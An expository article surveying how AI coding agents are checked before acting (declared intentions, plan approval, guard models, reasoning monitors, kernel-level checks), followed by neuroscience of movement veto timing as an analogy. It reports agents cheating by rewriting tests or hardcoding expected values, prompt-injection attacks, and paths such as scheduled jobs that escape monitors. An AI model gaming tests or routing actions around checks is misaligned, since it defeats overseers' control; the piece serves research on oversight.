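A developer can require an agent to declare its intention instead of inferring it from the agent's activations. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into the software that runs a coding agent's commands. Each shell command must come with a reason of at least 20 characters and one of seven labels, or the software rejects it. With three of the labels, such as "collect-info", the agent promises that the command will only read files. Others, such as "change-state" and "cleanup", allow changes.

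After each command, the software compares the files with their earlier state and records any contradiction with the agent's label for that command. If the agent labels a command as a read-only experiment and the command switches off a failing test, the file change shows that the label is false. An optional mode also refuses to run a command if its label is read-only but the command's text contains an editing operation.

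Bobadilla and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. In 49 of 400 completed runs, the agent cheated by changing the tests or by tailoring its code to them. The cheating was evident from the records in 44 of those runs. One agent's stated reason was that it was inserting a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

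In all 44 cases, human readers recognised the cheating from the stated reason. The automatic comparison of labels with effects found a contradiction in only 3 runs, all of which the readers had also caught. One cause is a gap in the design. Agents usually edited code with a separate file tool, and the software labels those edits itself, so the agent makes no claim that could be false.

The 90 per cent figure also does not measure false alarms, because the readers judged only runs in which the agent had cheated. These agents had no reason to hide what they were doing, since the records had no effect on them during the test. An agent penalised in training for admitting that it cheated might learn to write blander reasons. In the five runs that went undetected, the reasons were already vague or described only the fault in the test.

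A declaration is easier to use than a similarity score because it names a purpose that a reviewer can compare with the command. But it contains only what the model writes, and the model's activations sometimes contain more information. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), a probe predicted whether an agent's last step had taken effect more accurately than the model's own output score did, by 0.16 to 0.24 in AUROC. Mehta found that agents' ratings of their own confidence predicted errors hardly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Agreement between runs predicted errors better, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.74.

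But a probe may respond to the model's situation instead of its choice, as with the tool-call probes described earlier. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested a Qwen model on tasks containing planted malicious instructions. A probe flagged all 141 of the model's unsafe tool calls at least one step early, but the paper attributes the signal to the model's situation, not to an action it had chosen. Mehta and Datta had the same difficulty with the retrieved text.

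An agent's statement of what it will do is most reliable when it concerns the next action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three models play poker and state each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of the time. When a program instead inferred the decision from free text, it reported mismatches 22 to 26 per cent of the time for two of the models, largely because the reasoning mentioned several options.

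A reviewer could trust the label to show what the model would do, but couldn't rely on the explanation to show why. In 218 of 1,928 decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a rule and plausible numbers, then chose an action that didn't follow from them. Once, it put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and restated a rule that required a raise, but called because its hand was of "marginal strength".

Longer declared plans are much less reliable. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan, then carry it out in an ordinary loop of thoughts and actions. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 12 and 68 per cent of runs completed the planned steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between. For plans of more than ten steps, the highest figure was about 33 per cent, and several were zero. Some of these departures may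 have been sensible responses to new information, but someone who approved such a plan at the start would often have approved something different from what the agent did.

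## Checking written plans and proposed actions before they run

The software that runs an agent's commands can hold each one until a check finishes, whereas a stop signal sent while the agent is acting can arrive too late. The designer therefore chooses the last point at which somebody can still stop the agent. For the disk agent, that point could be when it has listed its steps, when it has written the command to delete `render_cache`, or when it is about to report back to the developer.

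The last of these is too late for the folder. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a guard model, which judges whether an agent's behaviour is safe, and uses it to audit a whole run just before the agent delivers its final reply. An audit at that stage can keep a password out of the reply, but the tool calls have already run. Checking very early can miss a harmful step, because an agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the results, and the plan may leave out the detail that makes the step harmful.

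The check also needs the power to make the software hold back a call, because an agent can ignore a warning in its prompt. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested existing guard models on agents whose tasks contained malicious instructions. The guards detected 58.57 per cent of the attacks on average, and fewer than 37.26 per cent of the detected attacks failed. Many attacks still succeeded when the researchers passed the guards' output to the agent as extra text.

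### Approving a whole plan

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which a person approves the plan before the agent changes anything. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's plan mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes one in which the agent can read files, search documentation and ask questions, but can't modify files or run destructive commands.

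xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. That is sensible advice for saving time, but both of the deletion accidents described at the start happened during routine clean-up work, which a user might well have thought too simple for a plan.

In Claude Code's plan mode, a second model called a classifier can approve some commands to run while the user is still waiting for the plan. Anthropic's developer guide describes a similar arrangement, in which some plan-mode calls go to the developer's own code and others go to the classifier.

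Outside plan mode, the user can review actions one at a time in Claude Code's Manual mode, which requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. A few actions are never approved automatically in any mode, including `rm` commands that would remove what Anthropic calls a critical path. The documentation recommends auto mode for long tasks and for "reducing prompt fatigue", which implies that people get tired of approving one action after another.

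### Whether the agent keeps to the plan

Approving a plan is useful only if the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software. In the standard version, the agent's instructions contain a four-phase plan, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. The phases are to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

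The researchers scored each run on three measures. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result skips two of the four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5, and its fidelity is 1, so it scores 0.63. An agent that carries out all four phases but reproduces the bug before looking at the code scores 0.91.

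Models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added other work. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases. Compliance was higher in runs that fixed the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13 per cent on average.

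A four-phase plan is much coarser than one a person would want to approve. An agent could score 1 on this measure and still patch the wrong file. For more detailed plans, the best evidence here comes from Oota and colleagues, whose agents often departed from steps they had written themselves. Neither study used plans that a person had approved or measured how carefully people read a plan before approving it, so the benefit of human approval remains uncertain.

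Software can also enforce a plan's structure. Oota and colleagues had the model choose one of four kinds of planning, then passed the task to a program built for that kind. One program follows the plan without revising it, while another revises the remaining steps after each result. The programs succeeded on 92 per cent of simulated household tasks, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary agent given the plan, and on 44 per cent of software bugs, compared with 36 per cent.

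The method that worked best on household tasks carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result, so some of its gain probably came from extra attempts. An agent can't use this approach for actions that are irreversible. Enforcing a plan makes the original approval more important, because the software will carry out a bad plan as strictly as a good one.

### A model that audits the plan

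A model can review the plan instead of a person. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cases where the danger depends on the user. For example, suggesting an over-the-counter painkiller is harmless for most adults but could seriously harm someone who takes anticoagulants.

The system first infers a profile of the user from earlier conversations. From the profile and the current request, it writes a set of safety criteria, such as forbidden actions and limits on tools. A component called the Plan Monitor then compares the agent's list of steps with these criteria and returns one of three results:

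- **Pass**: the plan can go ahead.
- **Patched**: the plan can go ahead under constraints, such as a limit on a tool's parameters or on how often the agent may use it.
- **Replan**: the agent must write a new plan, with a short hint about the problem.

For the disk agent, a patched plan might allow deletion only inside a temporary folder, while a replan might come with a hint to look for a backup. A separate firewall enforces the constraints whenever the agent calls a tool. This design suits agents that stray from their plans, because the constraints still apply to actions the plan didn't list.

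Wu and colleagues tested the system on about 2,900 requests, each with a user profile and a correct decision to allow or refuse. They wrote 132 examples by hand and used GPT-4o to generate the rest. The system made the right decision 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for GPT-4o when it saw only the request. The system caught 61.6 per cent of the requests it should have refused, while the alternatives caught between 15 and 25 per cent.

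These scores are for the whole system, which also screens the request before the agent writes a plan. The Plan Monitor's own contribution is clearer from a test without it, in which the share of runs that a panel of three language models judged safe fell from 91.2 to 78.0 per cent. Removing the request screen instead lowered that share only to 83.3 per cent, although the paper describes that removal as the most damaging. Removing the Plan Monitor also reduced the share of clear, well-explained refusals from 89.2 to 24.6 per cent. Much of its value may therefore come from making the system refuse openly.

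The guard ran on GPT-4o, which also helped write the test and was one of the judges on the panel. This overlap may have favoured the system. However, the panel agreed closely with four human experts on 100 cases. The main results don't show how often the monitor chose each of its three responses, so it isn't clear how much the option to constrain a plan helps.

### Judging each proposed call

A guard can check a call after the agent has written it in full but before it runs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this. It reads the user's request, the available tools, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed call with its arguments. It then labels the call safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of risk. Unlike the risk-scoring probes described earlier, it doesn't need access to the agent's activations.

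A guard trained on ordinary examples could learn to treat certain tools as unsafe, much as a keyword rule rates every shell command as high risk. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues generated runs in groups. One run contains an unsafe action. Two others share its history up to that point, but the agent refuses the risky action in one and finds a safe way to continue in the other. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task. Adding the harmless runs raised the guard's F1 score on one benchmark from 69.2 to 75.2.

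The same paper shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a guard. The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe examples that four other models labelled correctly. The last model is a general one without guard training.

| Model | Safe examples | Unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 98.8 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 42.3 | 96.4 |
| TS-Guard | 94.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98.9 | 22.2 |

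The first model catches nearly everything but would make an agent almost unusable. StepGuard had a milder form of this problem. After its initial training, it correctly labelled 91.1 per cent of unsafe examples but only 69.3 per cent of safe ones. The researchers then trained it further with reinforcement learning, giving more weight to whichever group it was judging less accurately at the time. Its accuracy fell to 86.4 per cent on unsafe examples and rose to 78.4 per cent on safe ones.

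With the guard in front of Qwen3.6-35B, attacks succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.3 per cent on AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which attackers try to divert an agent from its task. Averaged over the two, attack success was 77.3 per cent lower than with no guard, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, the balanced training raised the agent's task completion rate by 5 to 7 percentage points and the attack success rate by 0.3 points.

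The guard did less well on AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests. It reduced the agent's score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent.

A guard of this kind can check only the text it is given, so it would have missed the pointers in the accident TechRadar described unless the agent had already listed them. It would help if the software worked out which files a command would affect and gave the guard that list.

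### Sending an action back for revision

Blocking a call often means abandoning the task. That is appropriate if the user asked for something harmful, but in many attacks the user's request is harmless and the malicious instruction is in a web page or file that the agent has read. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a guard with three responses. "Proceed" lets the action run, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" gives the agent written feedback and asks for a new plan and action, which the guard then checks. If the guard hasn't approved the action after three revisions, the run ends without executing it.

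They tested this with four agents on 2,040 cases, made by combining 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The attacker's instruction appeared either in the user's request or in a tool's result. The table gives average percentages over the four agents. The middle row uses the trained guard's language model before that training.

| Guard | Attacks succeeded, request / tool result | Original tasks completed, request / tool result |
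|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 / 69.0 | 15.4 / 41.5 |
| Untrained model | 5.6 / 5.4 | 26.3 / 26.5 |
| Trained guard | 13.0 / 7.8 | 64.5 / 72.7 |

The untrained guard stopped more attacks, but the agents refused more than half of the tasks. Training the guard to ask for revisions greatly increased the number of completed tasks but let some additional attacks through. Which guard is better depends on the harm an attack could do. For an agent that can transfer money, the additional successful attacks might be unacceptable.

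The guard issued 1,885 revision requests, and in 93.4 per cent of these cases it reached a final decision after one further attempt. Each extra attempt means running both the agent and the guard again, which makes the agent slower.

### Reading the reasoning as well

StepGuard mainly checks actions, while Sun and colleagues' guard also reads the short plan that accompanies each action. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the agent's full reasoning, which the agent finishes writing before the action runs.

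Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for monitors that read a model's reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so on a sufficiently hard task it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. If causing some harm is that hard, part of the plan should appear in the text. On easier tasks, a model may write down its plan even though it doesn't need to.

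"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning as fragile. Training that rewards only the final result could make the reasoning harder to read, and training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable could weaken the link between what it writes and what it does. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in activations instead of words.

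In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to measure how easily models can be monitored. In one kind of test, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behaviour, then checked whether a monitor could detect the influence from the model's reasoning. Most of the leading models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reading the reasoning worked better than looking only at actions. They found no material decline in monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

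Reasoning that explicitly describes a harmful aim is a good reason to hold an action. Harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the action is safe, partly because a model can settle on its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. The monitor also has little to read when an agent writes only one line of reasoning before deleting a folder. It is therefore best to check both the reasoning and the tool call.

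### Why most alarms can be false

Like the probes described earlier, checks on plans and calls can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90 per cent of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 plans, it catches 90 harmful ones and flags 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are real. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms might start to approve flagged plans without reading them properly.

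A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the plans the first check flagged, and that an alarm requires both checks to flag a plan. If their errors are independent, about two thirds of the alarms are real. If the second check also flags half of the harmless plans that the first check flagged, only 7.5 per cent are real. Two checks built on the same language model could easily share mistakes.

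Another option is to check only certain kinds of plan. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 plans involve deleting files, and these include 80 of the harmful ones. Checking only those 5,000 would make 42 per cent of alarms real, but would leave the other 20 harmful plans unchecked.

| Arrangement | Harmful plans caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Real alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every plan | 90 | 1,998 | 4 |
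| Two checks must agree, independent errors | 81 | 40 | 67 |
| Two checks must agree, half of false alarms shared | 81 | 999 | 7.5 |
| Either of two independent checks is enough | 99 | 3,956 | 2 |
| One check, only on plans that delete files | 72 | 98 | 42 |

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their cases are unsafe. In ATBench, one of the test sets in *AgentDoG 1.5*, 497 of 1,000 runs are unsafe. On its own test requests, 93.9 per cent of PSG-Agent's refusals were right, but its published scores imply that nearly half of those requests should have been refused and that it wrongly refused about 4 per cent of the rest. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2 per cent of its refusals would be right.

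StepGuard's final error rates would give an even lower figure, about 0.4 per cent, because it flagged 21.6 per cent of the safe examples. Ordinary work probably contains more obviously harmless actions than a safety benchmark does, so a deployed guard should raise fewer false alarms than this, though finding out how many would require a test on ordinary work.

Checking every call also creates more chances for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per call and independent errors, a harmless run of 50 calls has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^50). That may be tolerable if each alarm only prompts the agent to revise its action, but people will probably switch the guard off if each alarm stops the run until a person responds.

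### Actions that never reach the check

These figures assume that the action passes through the check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and shows which of them a check can cover from different positions. Coverage of some paths depends on how the system is set up, so the table counts only those that a check in each position always covers.

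| Position of the check | Paths covered, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls over HTTP | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway that also carries local tool calls | 3 | The full request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

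The kernel is the core of the operating system, so nearly every action passes through it. But a check there can detect only that a process is opening or deleting a file, not the request or tool call that led to it. The checks that have the most context for an action therefore cover the fewest ways an agent can act.

Five of the paths escape checks at every position above the kernel, even if a designer combines them. One is a background process that keeps running after the tool call returns, and another is a job the agent hands to the system's scheduler. If the disk agent scheduled a clean-up for midnight, a guard might approve the command that created the job and never inspect the deletion.

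Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by running 15 scripted actions, without a language model, while a sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. With a permission system and a gateway in place, all seven tool calls went through a check, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked.

The kernel check also covered less in testing than in theory. ActPlane, a tool that enforces rules in the kernel, checked seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message because it monitors only certain kinds of event. Combining a check inside the agent software with one in the kernel would cover more than either alone, but the scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths, so coverage of the other 11 is only predicted. An action also counts as checked whenever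 it passes through a control, even if the control makes the wrong decision.

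## When a human movement can no longer be stopped

Software can hold an agent's command until a check finishes, which is not possible with a person's movement. Neuroscientists have therefore asked when the brain commits to a movement and how late the person can still cancel it. They have argued for decades about whether a build-up of brain activity shows that a decision has already begun. Researchers who look for commitment points in language models face much the same problem.

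The argument concerns the readiness potential, a drift in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up a second or more before a voluntary movement. Kornhuber and Deecke discovered it in 1965. Other activity tends to hide the drift in a single recording, so neuroscientists record many movements, line the recordings up at the moment of movement and average them.

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the timing of the readiness potential with when people became aware of wanting to move. Each participant watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, waited for one full turn, and then flexed the fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The results come from five students, who made 40 movements in each series.

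In series where the students reported no planning, the main part of the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle became active. The students reported feeling the urge to move only 192 ms before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin even a spontaneous act unconsciously. They thought a person could still veto the act in the last 150 to 200 ms, and some students reported urges that they had suppressed without moving.

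Errors in reading the clock don't explain the gap. When the students timed a faint pulse on the hand instead, their reports were early by an average of only 47 ms. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes a better objection, that the students had already agreed to move before the readiness potential began. Their awareness of the exact timing may have come late, but not their awareness of the decision to move. The finding also may not extend to more important choices. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, some recent experiments suggest that the readiness potential is absent before more deliberate decisions.

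### Averaging backwards from the movement

Libet assumed that the decision begins when the average starts to rise. A simple game shows why it might not. A counter starts at 0, and a fair coin moves it up or down by 1 at each toss. A light flashes when the counter first reaches 3. One toss before the flash, the counter must be at 2. Two tosses before, it must be at 1, because the only other way to reach 2 is from 3, and the counter hasn't reached 3 yet. If you line up many runs on the flash and average them, the counter seems to climb steadily towards 3, although the coin was fair throughout.

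Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that the readiness potential could arise in much the same way. In their model, a level of activity x changes at each small time step Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is a weak, constant urge to respond, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and cξ is random noise. The movement begins when the activity x crosses a threshold. The chosen values were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would settle at I/k = 0.22, about three quarters of the way to the threshold, so it crosses only when a random fluctuation pushes it higher.

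Libet and colleagues had considered a random process of this kind, but argued that something in the brain would still have to shift it when the readiness potential began, so the act would still start unconsciously. The coin game suggests that no such shift is needed, because choosing only the stretches that end in a crossing is enough to produce the rise.

Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to how long about 15 people waited before pressing a button, then used the same settings to predict the readiness potential. The prediction closely matched its shape (r² = 0.96) up to 150 ms before the press. The researchers place the decision to move at about that point, roughly when people report feeling the urge.

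A good fit doesn't rule out other explanations, so the researchers also tested a new prediction. At random moments, a click told participants to press at once. If activity constantly drifts up and down, people should respond faster when the click comes while it is near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect. The researchers also excluded the 4 per cent of trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

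The experiment shows that ongoing fluctuations affect how quickly people move, but it does not show that the readiness potential consists only of these fluctuations. Schurger and colleagues say they have not proved their account. Schurger later revised the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential* (2018) to use noise in which each value depends on earlier ones, as in real brain activity.

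*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) gives some support to the older view. In the study, people skipped a tedious wait either when they chose to or when instructed. Recordings from different trials became more alike before self-initiated skips than before instructed ones, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The random model also predicts some convergence, since every trial has to approach the same threshold, so the two accounts differ on how much convergence to expect and when.

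People also seem unable to move without a readiness potential. In *Suppress Me if You Can* (2021), participants saw the size of their readiness potential after every movement and tried to make it smaller, but the researchers found no evidence that they could. The paper suggests that the signal may be an involuntary part of voluntary action. But the rise would be just as hard to suppress if it came from selecting the moments before a threshold crossing, so the result doesn't show which account is right.

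### A race between going and stopping

Researchers can directly measure how late a person can stop a movement. In the stop-signal task, which Logan and Cowan introduced in 1984, participants respond to a "go" signal as fast as they can. On a minority of trials, a stop signal follows after a delay, and participants must try to withhold their response. *A reaction-time adjusted PSI method for estimating performance in the stop-signal task* explains that longer delays make it harder to stop.

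Logan and Cowan modelled this as a race. The go signal starts one process, the stop signal starts another, and the first to finish determines what happens. The movement occurs if

go time < stop delay + stopping time.

Suppose a person's stopping time is 200 ms, and their go times are 300, 340, 380, 420 and 460 ms, all equally likely.

| Stop delay (ms) | Stopping finishes at (ms) | Go times that win | Movements that still occur (%) |
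|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | None | 0 |
| 150 | 350 | 300, 340 | 40 |
| 250 | 450 | 300, 340, 380, 420 | 80 |

A successful stop leaves nothing to observe, so researchers have to infer the stopping time. If a person fails to stop on 40 per cent of trials with a delay of 150 ms, they find the time by which 40 per cent of ordinary responses have occurred. If that is 350 ms, the stopping time is 350 − 150 = 200 ms.

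This calculation treats the stopping time as constant. *Stopping eyes and hands* says this is unlikely to be strictly true, though the estimates are usually stable. The standard model also assumes that the two processes don't affect each other. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* develops versions without that assumption.

### A duel with a brain-computer interface

A self-initiated movement has no go signal, so an experimenter doesn't know when to send the stop signal. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, solved this with a brain-computer interface, a system that reads brain activity and responds to it in real time. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes the experiment at length in his doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*.

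Ten people played a game against a computer. After a light turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press a foot button at any time, unless the light turned red. They earned a bonus for presses that the red light didn't interrupt, and for waiting longer before they pressed.

In the first stage, the red light came on at random. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish brain activity in the 1.2 seconds before a movement from activity in the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. In the second stage, the classifier examined the latest 1.2 seconds of brain activity every 10 ms and turned the light red when its output crossed a threshold. In the third stage, the researchers told participants that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome.

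| Outcome | Random red light | Interface active | Interface active, told to be unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Began to move, then stopped | 2.2 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Did not move after a red light | 30.1 | 33.5 | 30.0 |

Trying to be unpredictable made almost no difference, either to the outcomes or to the readiness potential.

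The last row is ambiguous because some of these people may have cancelled a movement and others may not have been about to move. The researchers had anticipated this problem. In 40 per cent of trials in the second and third stages, the interface recorded its prediction but left the light green, so the participant always went on to press. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before the calf muscle became active. People hardly ever moved when the light turned red more than 200 ms before the muscle would have become active.

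People must therefore have cancelled movements that would otherwise have happened. This follows even if some of the early predictions were lucky guesses, because the silent trials show that a movement was coming anyway. The silent trials don't show that the brain had already chosen the movement at that moment. On Schurger's account, a red light 400 ms before the movement would arrive before the decision, and the person would not decide to move.

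Red lights in the last 200 ms before the muscle became active came too late to prevent the movement from starting, but people could often still stop before pressing the button. The race model explains why. The button press comes about 316 ms after the muscle becomes active. If stopping takes 200 ms and the light turns red 100 ms before the muscle becomes active, stopping finishes 100 ms after the muscle becomes active, in time to prevent the press. If the light turns red 150 ms after the muscle becomes active, stopping finishes 350 ms after the muscle becomes active, which is too late.

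The 200 ms limit depends partly on how long people take to see a red light and react, so it doesn't mark a fixed moment at which the brain commits. Another method gives a later limit. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett found people could no longer hold back when a probe came about 130 ms before the action.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that discusses the duel, adds that the limit probably varies between trials and may be impossible to identify in any single one. It advises against letting an interface trigger critical actions as soon as it detects an intention, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider. The same caution would apply to software that saves time by running an agent's tool call before the model has finished writing it.

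### When an agent is in a race

The race model fits an agent whose monitor runs beside it and cannot hold a command back. Suppose the disk agent's command takes 600 ms to delete `render_cache`. The monitor raises an alarm 250 ms after the command starts, and the software needs another 400 ms to kill the process. Stopping would therefore finish at 650 ms, 50 ms after the folder has been deleted.

A deletion does more damage the longer it runs, unlike a button press. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 files in less than two minutes removed more than 400 a second on average. At that rate, if a stop signal had taken two seconds to work, the agent would still have deleted at least 800 files, but most of the rest would have survived.

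A monitor can gain much more time by reading the agent's reasoning or activations before the command starts. In the maze study, the preferred move settled a median of 523 tokens before the text stated it. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, that is about ten seconds, compared with a fifth of a second for a person in the duel. The monitor still can't be sure that the preference has settled.

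If the software holds each call until a check approves it, there is no race between the check and the action, so the comparison with people no longer holds. A person's reaction time limits how late they can stop a movement, whereas a slow check only delays the agent. The race returns if the software runs the call anyway when the check takes too long, or if the action bypasses the check.

### Lining up reasoning traces

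Schurger's warning about averages applies more directly to reasoning traces. This is an extrapolation, because Schurger and colleagues were writing about brain recordings, and none of the studies of reasoning traces described earlier tests their argument on language models. But as with the brain recordings, researchers find the commitment point in a reasoning trace by looking back from the outcome.

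Suppose a model's confidence in deleting the folder drifts up and down at random as it reasons. A researcher marks the last point in each trace at which "delete" becomes the top-ranked action, lines up many traces on that point and averages them. By definition, another action ranked higher just before that point, and "delete" ranked first from then on. The average confidence will tend to rise before that point, as in the coin game, even if nothing in the earlier reasoning was leading to deletion.

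The largest-jump rule can mislead researchers in a different way. If they line up traces on each one's biggest rise in confidence, the average must show a sharp step there, even when every trace is noise.

Averaging can also hide a real jump, as it may have done in the maze study. Aligning the traces at their estimated commitment points prevents this only if the estimates are exact. In the invented example below, confidence in all three traces jumps from 0.20 to 0.90 in a single sentence. The researcher's estimate of the commitment point is exact for one trace, one sentence late for another and one sentence early for the third.

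| Sentence relative to the estimated point | Exact | Estimate late | Estimate early | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| +1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average suggests that the model made up its mind gradually over three sentences, which happened in none of the traces.

These errors matter for monitors as well as theories. Schurger and colleagues expect brain-computer interfaces that rely on slow fluctuations to raise false alarms, because activity often approaches the threshold without crossing it. A probe trained only on the reasoning before harmful actions could also raise false alarms, since its training data would not include cases where a similar rise occurred but no harmful action followed.

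Researchers can guard against this by plotting individual traces and forcing answers at points they chose before the run, much as the random clicks did. They could also compare the reasoning before each commitment point with reasoning from runs in which confidence in deletion rose just as high and then fell. If a probe can't distinguish the two until the last sentence, the earlier build-up gives no reliable warning that the agent will delete the folder.

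## Looking ahead in brains and in models

Pressing a button takes so little planning that measuring its point of no return can't show whether a brain works through possible futures before it acts. Neuroscientists have looked for that kind of planning in rats that choose routes through mazes. They record from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons, called place cells, each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot.

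By recording many place cells at once, researchers can estimate a rat's position from its brain activity. A common method applies Bayes' rule to the cells' firing in a short window of time:

P(position | firing) ∝ P(firing | position) × P(position).

Researchers learn how the cells fire at each position by recording them while the rat walks around. Suppose cell A fires at a fork, cell B halfway along the left arm and cell C at its end. If A, B and C fire in quick succession while the rat stands at the fork, the position decoded from their firing moves down the left arm although the rat hasn't moved.

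Johnson and Redish reported such sweeps in 2007. When rats paused at a choice point, the decoded position moved ahead of them, first along one arm and then along another. A review of spatial navigation, *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, cites this as evidence that place cells help plan paths.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) looked for sequences of neural activity that lead to a goal. *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks*, which models their recordings, describes the experiment. Rats searched a 2 by 2 metre arena with 36 possible reward sites while the researchers recorded 250 neurons. The reward alternated between a home site, which the rat knew, and a site it had to discover, so the rat kept starting for home from different places. Before it set off, brief sequences tended to run from its current position to the home site, and they predicted the path it then took. This held even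 for combinations of start and goal that were new to the rat, so the sequences were not just replays of earlier trips.

### Planning, memory or learning

Similar sequences occur when a rat is resting or asleep. In replay, place cells that fired during an earlier experience fire again in the same order, compressed into about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Many neuroscientists think this helps to store the memory. Others think it helps the animal learn which actions lead to rewards without repeating them. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* lists studies of replay for routes that rodents recently took, routes they might take next, and places with unusually large rewards. No single purpose obviously explains all three.

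Replay may serve different purposes at different times. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After people had learned the outcome and had no choice coming up, replay favoured paths they had visited less often in the recent past, as one would expect if replay protected fading memories.

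Recordings from rats about to start a run also suggest planning. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, rats waited in a start box before running to one of three sand-filled wells. Of the cells active in the box, 64 per cent represented routes out to the wells and only 3.6 per cent represented routes back, though 39 per cent were active in both directions. If the activity reflected a general memory of the arena, it should have represented the two directions more equally.

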